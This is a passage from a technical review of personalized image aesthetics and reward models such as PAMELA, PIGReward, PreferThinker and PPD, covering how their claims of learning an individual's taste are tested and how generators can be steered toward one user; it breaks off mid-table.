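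Only the second term depends on what the user liked. The first is the plain average of the pictures the user saw, and with 15 pictures it varies a lot by chance. Suppose the encoder maps a vivid picture to (1, 0) and a muted one to (0, 1).

| | Vivid pictures | Muted pictures | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who prefers vivid | two, both rated 4 | two, both rated 2 | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Dina, who prefers muted | two, both rated 2 | two, both rated 4 | (0.33, 0.67) |
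| New user with Dina's taste | three, all rated 2 | one, rated 4 | (0.60, 0.40) |

The new user agrees with Dina about everything but has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with her profile and 0.99 with Ben's. With K = 2, Ben's embedding gets 78% of the weight. Subtracting each user's average rating before computing profiles would fix this example, because the new user's profile would then point in the same direction as Dina's.

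### What the comparison with HPSv3 shows

For the 27 unseen users, Maerten and colleagues compared their predictor with pooled reward models.

| | Spearman, individual ratings | Pairwise accuracy, individual ratings | Spearman, average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 0.152 | 51.1% | 0.151 |
| Q-Align (aesthetics) | 0.268 | 59.3% | 0.327 |
| ImageReward | 0.284 | 59.8% | 0.231 |
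| HPSv3 | 0.402 | 64.3% | 0.508 |
| PAMELA predictor | 0.451 | 66.3% | 0.527 |

The slider is one reason all the accuracies are low, because the test counts even a tiny difference between two scores as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores, their predictor's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, while its lead over HPSv3 grew only slightly.

The PAMELA predictor is two percentage points more accurate than HPSv3, but information about the user may not be the reason. Unlike HPSv3, it was trained on other pictures from the same two generators as the test images. It also predicted average ratings better than HPSv3 did, without any information about users. The results have no confidence intervals. If the gain in correlation varied between users with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average gain of 0.049 across 27 people would have a standard error of 0.03.

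A better test of personalization is to remove parts of the predictor and see what happens. These correlations are averages over the three datasets.

| | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Full predictor | 0.556 | 0.498 |
| Without age, gender and other personal details | 0.573 | 0.490 |
| Without the description of the picture | 0.564 | 0.454 |
| Without the user embedding | 0.508 | 0.532 |

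The user embedding improved predictions for people whose ratings were in the training data. In PAMELA, these people had supplied over 300 ratings each on average. For new people, the embedding borrowed from similar users made predictions worse. Maerten and colleagues suggest this is because the model relies more on demographic details without the embedding, but those details made little difference to the full predictor. Poor matches between users, as in the example with Ben and Dina, could also explain the worse predictions.

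Maerten and colleagues kept the full predictor because it had the smallest gap between seen and unseen users of the versions with embeddings. A small gap isn't very useful in itself, and a developer could use the embedding for known users and leave it out for new ones.

More ratings from a new user also didn't always improve the predictions. With five neighbours, the correlation on PAMELA was 0.383 with 5 ratings, 0.388 with 10, 0.451 with 15, 0.419 with 20 and 0.418 with 25. More ratings shouldn't make a sound method worse, so much of this variation is probably chance. The main comparison uses the best of these settings, and Maerten and colleagues describe these figures as test results, so 0.451 is probably a little too high. With 5 or 10 ratings, the predictor did worse than HPSv3, which needs no ratings from the user.

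PAMELA is fairly good evidence that a model can learn the taste of people who have rated hundreds of pictures. The evidence for new users is weak, and the predictor did only a little better than chance for them on pairs that two users ranked in opposite orders. People preferred pictures that Maerten and colleagues optimized with the predictor, but all the target users in that study came from the training data.

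### PIGReward: working out a user's criteria

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduced PIGReward, which describes a user's taste in words. Users can read this description to see what was inferred about them, which they couldn't do with a list of numbers. PIGReward consists of two copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, each fine-tuned for a different step of the method.

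The first copy receives a user's past choices one at a time, each with the prompt, the chosen picture and the rejected one, and writes an explanation of each choice. The second receives all the explanations along with a new prompt and two new pictures. It writes criteria that suit this user and these pictures, scores both pictures on each criterion, adds up the scores and picks a winner. If Ana chose a misty harbour over a sunny one and a loose sketch over a sharp photograph, the criteria for two pictures of a mountain lake might be soft light, visible brushwork and muted colour.

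Lee, Heo and Lee trained the first copy on ordinary choices from Pick-a-Pic. For each pair, they had the model write one explanation of why the real winner was better and one of why the loser was better, then used DPO to make it more likely to write the first kind. For the second copy, they had GPT-4o write between 4,000 and 5,000 examples of the whole scoring process, discarded those that picked the wrong winner or had fewer than three criteria, and trained this copy to imitate the rest. Neither copy needs further training for a new user.

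PIGBench was built to test the model. GPT-4o expanded short, open-ended prompts into four versions each, with different styles and content, and SDXL generated the pictures. Removing sets that seemed unlikely to divide people left 100 sets of four. Annotators ranked the pictures in 5 to 15 sets each, which produced 75 user records.

| | Pick-a-Pic | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, without past choices | 51.0% | 51.9% |
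| UnifiedReward, a pooled model, without past choices | 48.5% | 67.9% |
| Untrained Qwen2-VL-7B, with past choices | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o, with past choices | 46.9% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward, with past choices | 63.8% | 84.9% |

The PIGBench result is impressive but rests on very few comparisons. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 53 or 106 comparisons (45 out of 53 is 84.9%). With 53, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 92%. PIGBench is also easier than most real use because the four pictures in each set differ in content as well as style, and Lee, Heo and Lee had already removed the sets they expected people to agree on. Users of real generators often have to choose between much more similar pictures.

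On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward was only two points more accurate than the same language model without this training. Training only one of the two copies left accuracy at or below 50%, while training both raised it to 64%. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of past choices increased from one to eight.

### PreferThinker: a profile with five entries

In *PreferThinker*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe every user's taste with the same five visual elements. They listed 15 elements that often appear in people's prompts and asked 100 participants to choose the five that mattered most. The most frequently chosen were art style, colour, detail, art medium and saturation. Each user has one profile for likes and another for dislikes, and each profile describes all five elements, as in "ink drawing, slate blue, sparse detail, paper, low saturation".

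PreferThinker predicts both profiles from pictures the user liked and disliked. It then scores two new pictures from 1 to 5 on each element, adds up each picture's scores and picks the one with the higher total.

No large dataset linked real people to profiles like these, so Xu, Zhou and colleagues simulated 80,000 users. They drew the profiles at random from a vocabulary of 288 words, gave 20,000 of the users more than one taste, and added each user's words to ordinary prompts to generate 1.36 million pictures. Claude 3.7 was then given the profiles and the right answers, and wrote reasoning to connect them. Filtering left 60,000 examples.

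Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learned to imitate Claude's reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for picking the right picture, using the right format and predicting a profile close to the true one. Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the words of the two profiles and the pictures that a generator made from them. For unseen users with several tastes, accuracy was 65% before training, 82% after imitation and 93% after reinforcement learning. Without the reward for predicting the profile, final accuracy was 89%.

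| | Simulated users, one taste | Simulated users, several tastes | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 51.2% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| PreferThinker | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.7% |

The simulated users in the table were not seen in training, but their profiles draw on the same vocabulary as the training users' profiles. The model has to recognise which picture matches the style words a user likes, and GPT-4o can mostly do that without special training. Because the profiles are random, the users also have no shared taste for PickScore to predict, so its accuracy is close to chance.

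With real people, the advantage disappeared. PreferThinker matched GPT-4o and did slightly worse than PickScore, which ignores the user. Xu, Zhou and colleagues point out that PickScore had been trained on Pick-a-Pic, and argue that the choices in it mostly reflect general preferences. Both points are fair, but the profile's five elements also leave out a lot. The researchers acknowledge that real taste also depends on what a picture shows and on the user's background. For example, the profile can't record that someone likes pictures of people laughing.

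*PIPBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines real and simulated users in one benchmark. It uses psychological and demographic profiles both to collect data from real people and to generate more with AI agents. Each test supplies a few pictures the user liked and a short prompt. *PIPBench* reports that existing methods for personalized generation have key limitations. Keeping separate scores for real and simulated users would be sensible, given how far PreferThinker's accuracy fell between the two.

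### Preference tokens that similar users share

Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, fine-tuned IDEFICS2-8B, another language model that accepts images, to predict whether a user will like a picture. The model uses the picture and eight of the user's past choices, without a written profile or a search for similar people.

They also added ten preference tokens, which are lists of numbers learned in training and shared by all users. One token might come to represent dramatic skies, for instance. The model uses attention, a way of weighting some parts of its input more than others, to set how much each token counts based on the user's past choices. Two people with similar histories should therefore get similar weights. Nobody has to sort users into groups, and predictions for a new user can draw on patterns learned from others.

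The training loss has two parts. The first rewards the right label, "like" or "dislike", for each picture separately. The second compares the two pictures in a pair. If M⁺ is the model's output for "like", one of its terms is

$$-\log \sigma\big(M^+(\text{liked}) - M^+(\text{disliked})\big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss for a single user's choice. A matching term does the same for "dislike".

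Mo, Ba and colleagues trained their model on 2,267 users from Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested it on 70 others. It picked the liked picture in 61.7% of pairs, compared with 57.7% for a PickScore model trained on the same dataset and 50.3% for IDEFICS2 without fine-tuning. When the model had to find one liked picture among three disliked ones, where guessing gets 25%, adding the tokens raised its accuracy only from 35.7% to 37.5%. Most of the improvement came from training on real users' histories.

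They also gave 200 of the test cases to ten human experts, who studied eight of a user's past choices and guessed the next one. The experts were right 57.6% of the time and the model 60.5%. With 200 cases, that difference is too small to settle which is better, but the experts' low score shows that even people learn little about a user's taste from eight choices.

### Three tests on one dataset

All three of these models have results on Pick-a-Pic, but the researchers selected users and pairs differently. PickScore's accuracy shows how much this matters.

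| Test by | PickScore | Personal model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Heo and Lee (PIGReward) | 51.0% | 63.8% | +12.8 |
| Mo, Ba and colleagues (preference tokens) | 57.7% | 61.7% | +4.0 |
| Xu, Zhou and colleagues (PreferThinker) | 67.9% | 65.7% | −2.2 |

PreferThinker has the highest published accuracy of the three personal models, but it is the only one that scored lower than PickScore. PickScore's accuracy varies by 17 points between tests and the personal models' by only 4, so ranking the three by published accuracy would be a mistake. Ranking them by their lead over PickScore is also unreliable, because the lead depends on how ties are counted and whether PickScore's training data included the test pairs.

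### Which approach suits which use

| | PAMELA predictor | PIGReward | PreferThinker | Preference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from a new user | 15 ratings and personal details | 4 to 15 choices in tests | about 5 liked and 5 disliked pictures | 8 choices |
| Output | one score | winner of a pair | winner, with scores on five elements | probability of liking |
| Work per judgement | small network, after encoding the picture | 7-billion-parameter model writes its reasoning | 0.8 seconds without written reasoning | one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model |
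| Profile people can read | no | yes, in free text | yes, five entries | no |
| Users in the training data | real | real, with reasoning by GPT-4o | simulated | real |

Speed matters most when a developer uses the model to search for better pictures. Finding the best of 20 pictures by comparing pairs takes 19 comparisons, so five rounds of prompt search with 20 pictures each take 95. Those comparisons would take a little over a minute with PreferThinker, at 0.8 seconds each, and about 20 minutes with GPT-4o, at the 12.9 seconds each that Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured. Leaving out the written reasoning lowered PreferThinker's average accuracy on simulated users from 94.5% to 93.2%, so a developer could skip the reasoning during the search and generate it only for the final picture.

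A model like the PAMELA predictor suits a service whose regular users have each rated hundreds of pictures. Scoring one picture for a thousand users takes little compute because the large encoders process the picture only once. The developer should retrain the model on ratings of pictures from new generators, and test whether it predicts new users' ratings better without the user embedding.

PIGReward is a better fit when people have made only a few choices and want to know why the system picked a picture. It is too slow for scoring thousands of candidates. Its explanations are also guesses, because the first copy is told which picture won and writes a plausible reason, which may not be the user's own. Letting users correct the explanations would make them more useful, and a developer could check whether the corrections improve predictions.

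PreferThinker's short profile is easier to correct and to add to a prompt, which helps when users mostly care about style. But its results on Pick-a-Pic give little reason to choose it over a pooled model for predicting real people's choices. Preference tokens are a reasonable option for a company that has a log of choices from thousands of people but only a few choices from each new user, although fine-tuning on that log without the tokens would probably work nearly as well.

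Some newer methods learn much less about each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal weights to a set of existing reward scores, and *PIPE*, by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, describes each user as a mixture of a few basic types. A good pooled model is still the safer starting point for a user with fewer than about ten ratings or choices.

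## Testing whether a predictor has learned a person's taste

A personal model can beat a pooled one without learning anything about its user's taste. It may have learned only how harshly the user rates, or just be better at predicting what most people like. Four checks help rule out these explanations: scoring the model separately for each user, training a control on average ratings, testing the model on pairs that users disagree about, and comparing it with people who try to guess someone else's ratings.

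### Scoring each user separately

A correlation calculated over all users' pooled ratings gives a model credit for predicting how harshly each user rates. In the Vienna study, differences in how generously people rated accounted for about 13.4% of the variance in ratings of paintings, so a model that always predicted the user's average rating would get a correlation of √0.134, or about 0.37. A model that perfectly predicted each painting's mean rating would get 0.40. Adding each user's offset would raise that to 0.54 without changing the predicted ranking of paintings for any user.

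Calculating a rank correlation for each user and averaging the results removes this effect. But the correlation is undefined when a model gives all of a user's pictures the same score, and the developer has to decide how to count that user. Ryu and Yanaka leave such users out. When they showed Qwen3-VL 4B ten of each user's rated photographs and asked it to rate new ones, the correlation was undefined for 153 of 200 users. The published average of 0.197 covers only the other 47. Counting the 153 as zero would lower it to about 0.05.

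The average correlation is also imprecise unless it covers many users. Ryu and Yanaka's 95% confidence intervals for photographs extend about 0.02 on either side of the average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 between users' correlations. With the same variation, the margin would be 0.045 for the 40 PARA test users in the PRAC study by Yang, Gu and colleagues, 0.06 for their 22 AADB users and 0.075 for their 14 REAL-CUR users. Many differences between published methods are smaller than these margins. Comparing two models on the same users is more precise, because a person who is hard to predict lowers both scores.

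### Average ratings as a control

Scoring a model separately for each user doesn't show whether it has learned private taste or only shared taste. To find out, a developer can train the same model twice, once on the user's own ratings and once on the average ratings of the same pictures. If both versions predict the user equally well, the user's own ratings added nothing useful.

Ryu and Yanaka ran this control for 200 PARA users and 200 LAPIS users. They prompted a vision-language model to assess each picture's aesthetics and took the hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally, from a middle layer. They then used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict ratings from these numbers. Each user supplied 100 ratings for training and 50 for testing. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the predictions and the user's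 test ratings.

| Vision-language model | Photographs, own ratings | Photographs, average ratings | Artworks, own ratings | Artworks, average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.604 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.611 | 0.603 | 0.568 | 0.420 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.591 | 0.596 | 0.573 | 0.420 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.591 | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.413 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.571 | 0.416 |

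Users' own ratings raised the correlation by about 0.15 with every model on artworks but made almost no difference on photographs. A developer who looked only at R² would have missed the lack of improvement on photographs. For Qwen3-VL 2B, R² there was 0.36 with own ratings and 0.04 with average ratings, mostly because a user's own ratings show how high that user tends to score.

PIAA-ICI, the specialized network that Ryu and Yanaka trained on PARA, had a correlation of 0.620 on photographs, only 0.017 above the Qwen3-VL 4B control, which had no information about the user. On artworks, PIAA-ICI's correlation was 0.206, less than half the control's 0.420.

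PARA's raters mostly agree with the average, so Ryu and Yanaka repeated the test on the 50 who agreed with it least. For these "hard" users, Gemma 3 4B reached 0.463 with their own ratings and 0.422 with average ratings, a gain of 0.041, compared with 0.007 for the original 200. Personalization can therefore work for photographs, but the benefit is hard to see in an average over typical raters. Some of the hard users may just be careless raters, who also disagree with the average.

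With only 10 ratings, Qwen3-VL 2B did worse on photographs when trained on the person's own ratings (0.396) than in the control (0.446). The same model did better still (0.504) when asked for a score without any training. On artworks, training on the person's own ratings already did better than the control, at 0.392 against 0.336.

The control can win because average ratings are less noisy than one person's. A model that only ties with the control may still have learned some private taste, since noise in the user's ratings may have cancelled out the benefit. A fairer control uses equally noisy ratings from other people.

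*Undertone* includes both controls. Its method fits a separate ridge regression to each of 219 other PARA raters, using features from six vision-language models and three image encoders. It averages the regressions' weights to get a starting model, then adjusts those weights using a new user's ratings, mostly in directions where the other raters differ.

| Ratings from the user | Photographs | Photographs, hard users | Artworks |
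|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| 100 | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |

On Ryu and Yanaka's photograph test, the starting model beat every earlier personal model without any ratings from the user. Beating other personal models is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned someone's taste, so it is better to look at the gain from adding the user's own ratings. Replacing the user's 100 ratings with average ratings lowered the correlation by 0.038, to about its level with no user ratings. Replacing each one with a randomly chosen other person's rating of the same photograph lowered it by 0.051.

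A model that passes this test may still have learned only a crude version of a person's taste. Ryu and Yanaka trained models on users' ratings of figurative art and tested them on abstract art, and vice versa. The correlations dropped to slightly above those of untrained models prompted for a score. Since the LAPIS raters differ most in how much they like abstract art, a model could do well on the full set mainly by learning which of the two styles a person prefers. Calculating each user's correlation within one style would show how much else the model has learned.

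### Pairs on which users disagree

A more direct test uses only pairs of pictures that two users ranked in opposite orders. If Ana prefers a portrait to a harbour scene and Ben prefers the harbour scene, a model that predicts the same scores for every user must be right about one of them and wrong about the other. Its accuracy on these pairs is therefore exactly 50%, however well it predicts shared taste.

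Maerten and colleagues tested their PAMELA predictor this way. It got 61.4% of about 71,700 preferences right for users in the training data, and 55.2% of about 13,000 for new users. The first figure is good evidence that the predictor has learned something about individuals. The second is weaker evidence than 13,000 preferences would suggest, because those preferences come from only 27 people. If accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure would run from about 51% to 59%.

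The 50% baseline also assumes that the test counts equal numbers of users on each side of a disagreement. If two users prefer the portrait and one prefers the harbour, and all three count, a pooled model that picks the portrait scores 67%. Maerten and colleagues don't report HPSv3's accuracy on the same pairs, which would show whether 50% is the right comparison. Developers can avoid the problem by matching each user who prefers one image with exactly one who prefers the other.

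No model could get 100% on this test, because some disagreements are only noise. If scores are normally distributed with the variance components from the Vienna study, a perfect personal model would get about 79% of conflicting pairs right for paintings and 74% for faces.

### Near-ties

Noise in the ratings matters most when a person likes two pictures about equally. Suppose someone rates pictures on a slider from 0 to 100, and each rating is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. If the person's true opinions of two pictures differ by 5 points, the ratings will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If they differ by 25 points, this happens only about 4% of the time. A model that predicted the person's true opinions perfectly would therefore agree with the ratings on about 64% of the first kind of pair and 96% of the second.

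Noise of this kind probably explains why the PAMELA predictor's accuracy rose to nearly 80% when Maerten and colleagues left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than a set margin. The largest margin was the distance between two labels on the slider, such as "fair" and "good". But a margin makes the test easier for every model, so the rise isn't evidence of personalization. The predictor's lead over HPSv3 is a better indication, and it widened only slightly.

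A fixed margin can also exclude people who use a narrow range of scores. A 25-point margin, for example, would remove someone who rates every picture between 40 and 60. A margin based on each user's own spread of ratings would avoid this. Applying it to conflicting pairs would combine the two tests, since both users would then need clear and opposite preferences.

Developers should also apply the margin to one person's ratings rather than a group's votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) classes 14.2% of its comparisons from Pick-a-Pic as near-ties because people's choices split almost evenly, typically about 54.5% to 45.5%. Each person might still have a strong preference, so discarding these comparisons could remove the pairs that best test a personal model.

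### People who guess someone else's ratings

A model's error is easier to interpret when compared with the error of a person given the same information. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people rate 300 PARA photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A chatbot interviewer then asked each person 35 questions about the subjects, stories and everyday scenes they liked.

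Each participant also tried to predict the ratings of five others. For each one, they saw 255 of that person's ratings and a summary of the interview, described the person's taste in their own words, and then guessed the remaining 45 ratings without a time limit. At least two weeks after the first session, everyone rated those 45 photographs again.

The researchers' system starts with a network fine-tuned on the person's ratings. A language model then proposes new features in words, using the interview and the errors of a simple regression on the features found so far. Another language model scores how well each description fits each photograph, and a final model combines these scores with the network's prediction. The table shows how often each predictor had a smaller average error than the best of the five people who guessed.

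| Predictor | Beat the best human guesser |
|---|---|
| Full system with interview | 22 of 30 |
| Network fine-tuned on the person's ratings | 22 of 30 |
| GPT-5, shown 12 of the person's ratings | 16 of 30 |
| The person's own second ratings | 14 of 30 |
| Average rating of the other 29 participants | 8 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown 12 of the person's ratings | 5 of 30 |

The typical human guesser did worse than every other predictor, including the average of the other participants. Similarly, in the test by Mo and colleagues, experts predicted people's choices slightly less well than a model did. Beating a human guesser is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has learned a person's taste.

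Adding interview data lowered the system's average error only slightly, from 0.552 to 0.549 points. The network alone had an average error of 0.561. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because only the system with it was significantly better than the network, but a difference of 0.003 points is weak support for that.

They also suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person could later, because the system's error was smaller than the gap between the person's two sets of ratings. Noise alone could produce this result. If each rating contains random error with standard deviation σ, two ratings of the same picture differ by 1.13σ on average, while a perfect predictor's error averages only 0.80σ. For the same reason, a perfect personal model would predict the Vienna women's ratings better than their own earlier ratings did.

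Abe and colleagues also found that guessers' errors leaned toward their own taste. They correlated the guess minus the true rating with the guesser's own rating minus the true rating. Both differences subtract the true rating, so they tend to correlate even if guessers ignore their own taste. If the three ratings were independent and had equal variance, the correlation would be 0.5. People may well project their taste onto others, but a better test would check whether the guesser's own rating helps predict the guess once the true rating is known.

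The participants were all in their twenties, and 25 of the 30 were men. The study also measures average error, which a predictor can reduce by learning how harshly someone rates. That may be why the other participants' average ratings were such poor predictions. Subtracting each person's offset from their ratings first would make the comparison a better test of taste.

### Whether a benchmark fits some people better than others

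All of these checks use a fixed set of raters. In *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall question whether such benchmarks can evaluate personal models at all. They start from Immanuel Kant's view that calling something beautiful implies that all rational people should agree, and that disagreement comes from personal interests. Research on image aesthetics follows a similar pattern when it treats the average rating as a picture's true quality and a person's taste as a predictable departure from it. Feminist philosophers object that supposedly universal standards of taste tend to reflect the values of the people who set them.

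Goree, Khoo and Crandall derive a testable prediction from each side of this dispute. If the Kantian view is right, average ratings should fit everyone about equally well, and facts about the pictures and raters should explain the disagreements. If the feminist view is right, the averages should fit some people better than others, for reasons that those facts can't explain.

Goree, Khoo and Crandall asked 165 people to compare photographs from AADB. Everyone judged the same 20 pairs, plus 80 pairs that differed from person to person, and could choose either photograph or no clear preference. AADB's published scores predicted an average of 42.7% of a person's answers, with a range of 28.75% to 57.5% across people. The researchers take this range as support for the feminist view.

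Chance could produce nearly the same range. With 80 pairs per person, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points even if the scores fitted everyone equally well. Among 165 people, the lowest and highest accuracies would typically be about 28% and 57%. Better evidence for their claim comes from people who gave more ratings. The Gemma 3 4B model trained on average ratings had a correlation of 0.584 with the ratings of typical PARA users but only 0.422 with those of hard users.

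Their test of personalization is more convincing. They used the method of Ren and colleagues, which adds a personal correction to a generic score, and fitted it to each person's answers on the 20 shared pairs. Average accuracy on the other 80 pairs barely changed, but the standard deviation across people roughly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 points, which is too wide a spread to be due to chance. The method seems to have made predictions more accurate for some people and less accurate for others, so developers should report how many users get less accurate predictions from a personal model, as well as the average gain.

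Age, gender, race, education and first language didn't significantly predict who would disagree with AADB's scores. People agreed with the scores more often on pairs with animals and less often on pairs with military subjects. Together, all the factors explained only 2.3% of the disagreement, but much of the rest could be noise. Most participants also came from one university's mailing list.

Goree, Khoo and Crandall advise against benchmarks for personal models and recommend studies of specific groups of users instead. Testing on the intended users is sound advice, since Higashi found that personalization helped LAPIS raters far more than XPASS-Vis raters with the same artworks. But Goree, Khoo and Crandall's evidence doesn't rule out benchmarks in general. A dataset with many ratings per person can measure differences between users that 80 pairs are too few to measure. *DesignPref* (2025)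 collected 12,000 comparisons of app and website designs from 20 professional designers, or about 600 each. Models trained for individual designers beat the best pooled models on new pairs, though 20 designers are too few to represent other people.

*Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application* (Goree, Domingo and Crandall, 2025) tests models through use, as an alternative to benchmarks. In the study, 12 students tried four aesthetic models in a camera app that has no shutter button and lets the model decide when to take a photograph. The most accurate model on AVA scored 74.0% and the next 70.8%, but three of the four students who named a single favourite preferred the second most accurate. Some students also found that the two simplest models wouldn't photograph people, a failure that can't be seen in an accuracy figure. None of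 the models was personal, though, and 12 students are too few to establish which one most people would prefer. A study like this is more useful for finding out what users want from a model than for measuring whether it has learned their taste.

### Whether taste stays the same

All of these tests treat a person's taste as fixed. Goree, Domingo and Crandall point out that taste changes at every stage of life, so a rating that was right when someone gave it may be wrong later. The repeat ratings collected by Abe and colleagues aren't enough to measure how fast this happens, because a single repeat mixes lasting change with noise. Asking the same people again after a day, a month and a year would help separate the two. Agreement between old and new ratings will keep falling as the gap grows if taste is drifting, and stay level if the differences are mostly noise. With ratings from ordinary use,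 a developer can train on older ratings and test on newer ones to see how accurate the model will be once deployed.

The model may also cause some of the change. Goree, Khoo and Crandall worry that measuring taste could shape it, by treating some differences between people as legitimate and ignoring others. Two of the 12 students who tried the camera app wanted to rely on the model's taste over their own. If people come to like what a personal model keeps showing them, its accuracy will rise even if the model hasn't improved. A developer could test for this by showing the model's choices to one randomly selected group of users and varied pictures to another for several months, then having both groups rate the same new pictures. If the model, without retraining, predicted the first group's ratings better, its choices had probably shaped their taste.

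## Steering an image generator toward one user

A model that predicts Ana's taste doesn't make pictures. To get pictures that suit her, a developer has to pass information about her taste to the generator through the prompt, the sampling process, an added input or the generator's weights.

### Where taste can enter

Changing the prompt takes the least computation. A language model can add Ana's liking for mist and muted colours to whatever she types, and this works with any generator, even one that runs on another company's servers. Searching for the best wording takes more computation, since Maerten and colleagues' search with the PAMELA predictor renders up to 100 pictures. A developer can also use PIGReward's judgements to train a model that rewrites prompts. But a prompt can convey only what words describe and the generator's text encoder can take in. Stable Diffusion's encoder accepts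 at most 77 tokens (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024, *ViPer*).

During sampling, a developer can choose the starting noise, adjust the denoising steps or keep the best of several results. These methods don't change the generator's weights, so they can only produce images it can already draw.

A generator can take a list of numbers describing the user as an added input alongside the prompt. The developer trains extra layers once, on many users, and after that each new user needs only a new list. *Diffusion Priors for Lightweight Personalized Image Generation* avoids this fine-tuning. A separate model learns from likes, ratings and clicks to produce image embeddings for a particular user, and a pretrained generator turns these embeddings into pictures.

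Fine-tuning a copy of the generator for each user can change its output more than other methods can, because it can teach the generator styles it lacks. But it requires a training run and stored weights for every user. When Salehi and colleagues tried it, the images were personalized but low in quality.

| Where taste enters | Cost of a new user | Extra cost per picture | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
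| Prompt | a written profile | a language-model call, or many trial pictures | what words can describe; any generator |
| Sampling | a profile or small reward model | from almost nothing to dozens of times the usual work | what the generator can already draw; mostly needs access to its internals |
| Added input | a list of numbers | almost nothing | tastes covered by the shared training; each new generator needs its own training |
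| Weights | a training run and stored weights | nothing | can include new styles; can damage quality |

### PPD: one generator trained on thousands of users

In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced PPD, which adds an input representing the user to the image generator Stable Cascade. They trained it on Pick-a-Pic v2.

PPD builds a user's profile from four of that person's past choices between two images. LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts images, describes both images in each pair, explains how they differ and summarizes the differences in a written profile. PPD uses the model's activations at the last token of the profile as the user embedding. Adding a new user requires four choices but no further training.

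Dang and colleagues tested whether these embeddings distinguish people by training a classifier to recognise 300 users. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, far above chance. But Pick-a-Pic users write their own prompts, so someone who always asks for anime is easy to recognise from subject matter alone.

The embedding enters through cross-attention, the mechanism that brings the prompt into the picture. Each part of the picture produces a query Q, and each part of the prompt produces a key K and a value V. The better a query matches a key, the more of that key's value the generator mixes in. PPD computes extra keys and values from the user embedding and adds the two results:

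$$Z = \text{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{prompt}}, V_{\text{prompt}}) + \text{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{user}}, V_{\text{user}}).$$

Only the added layers change in training. They have 150 million weights, and a training run takes about two hours on eight H100 processors, according to the supplement to *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*.

The training is a version of Diffusion-DPO. It adds noise to the chosen and rejected pictures and measures the generator's squared error e in predicting that noise. For one choice by user u, the loss is

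$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(B\,\big[(e^{+}_{\text{old}} - e^{+}_{u}) - (e^{-}_{\text{old}} - e^{-}_{u})\big]\Big),$$

where + marks the chosen picture, − marks the rejected one, "old" is the original generator, and B is a positive number that depends partly on the noise level. Before training, both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. If B is 25, and the error falls by 0.03 on the chosen picture and rises by 0.01 on the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.31.

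Ordinary Diffusion-DPO uses the same formula without the user embedding. If Ana picks one picture and Ben picks the other, their choices cancel out. PPD can learn both because the generator receives a different embedding for each user.

Dang and colleagues first tested PPD with three scoring models standing in for users: CLIP, an aesthetic predictor and HPSv2. PPD's pictures beat Stable Cascade's on the matching score for 61%, 90% and 93% of prompts, respectively. On average, PPD achieved 70%, 54% and 77% of the gain from training a separate generator on each score. Sharing one generator therefore reduces the gain, but a developer with thousands of users can't train a separate one for each.

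For real users, the abstract gives a 76% win rate over Stable Cascade, averaged over new users who supplied four choices. The results section gives 78% for 192 new users, 83% for 277 users from the training data and 81% overall.

GPT-4o judged these pictures in place of the users. It received four of a person's choices and two new pictures, then predicted which of the two the person would prefer. (The smaller GPT-4o mini is listed in the supplement instead.) The model judged each pair in both orders, and Dang and colleagues dropped the pair if the answer changed. With one prompt per person, the 95% margin of error for the 192 new users is at least 6 percentage points.

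Dang and colleagues report that their judge matched users' real choices 83% of the time. GPT-4o did much worse in the Pick-a-Pic tests of PIGReward and PreferThinker. Dropping inconsistent answers removes the hardest pairs, which could explain part of the gap.

The win rate also mixes personalization with general improvement. Training on Pick-a-Pic makes a generator's pictures more popular with most people, and Dang and colleagues chose their training settings by the highest PickScore, a pooled measure. They report no win rate for real users against a generator trained on the same choices without the user embedding. A simpler control would be to give PPD another user's embedding and measure how far the win rate falls.

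### PIPE: each user as a mixture of types

Ryu and colleagues also add an input for the user, but PIPE computes it without a language model. It assumes K basic types of user, each with its own reward function, and describes a real user's reward as a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x) = \lambda_{u1}\, r_1(x) + \dots + \lambda_{uK}\, r_K(x).$$

Suppose K = 3, and the types like muted colours, dramatic light and fine detail. Two pictures of the same lake get these scores:

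| | Muted type | Dramatic type | Detail type |
|---|---|---|---|
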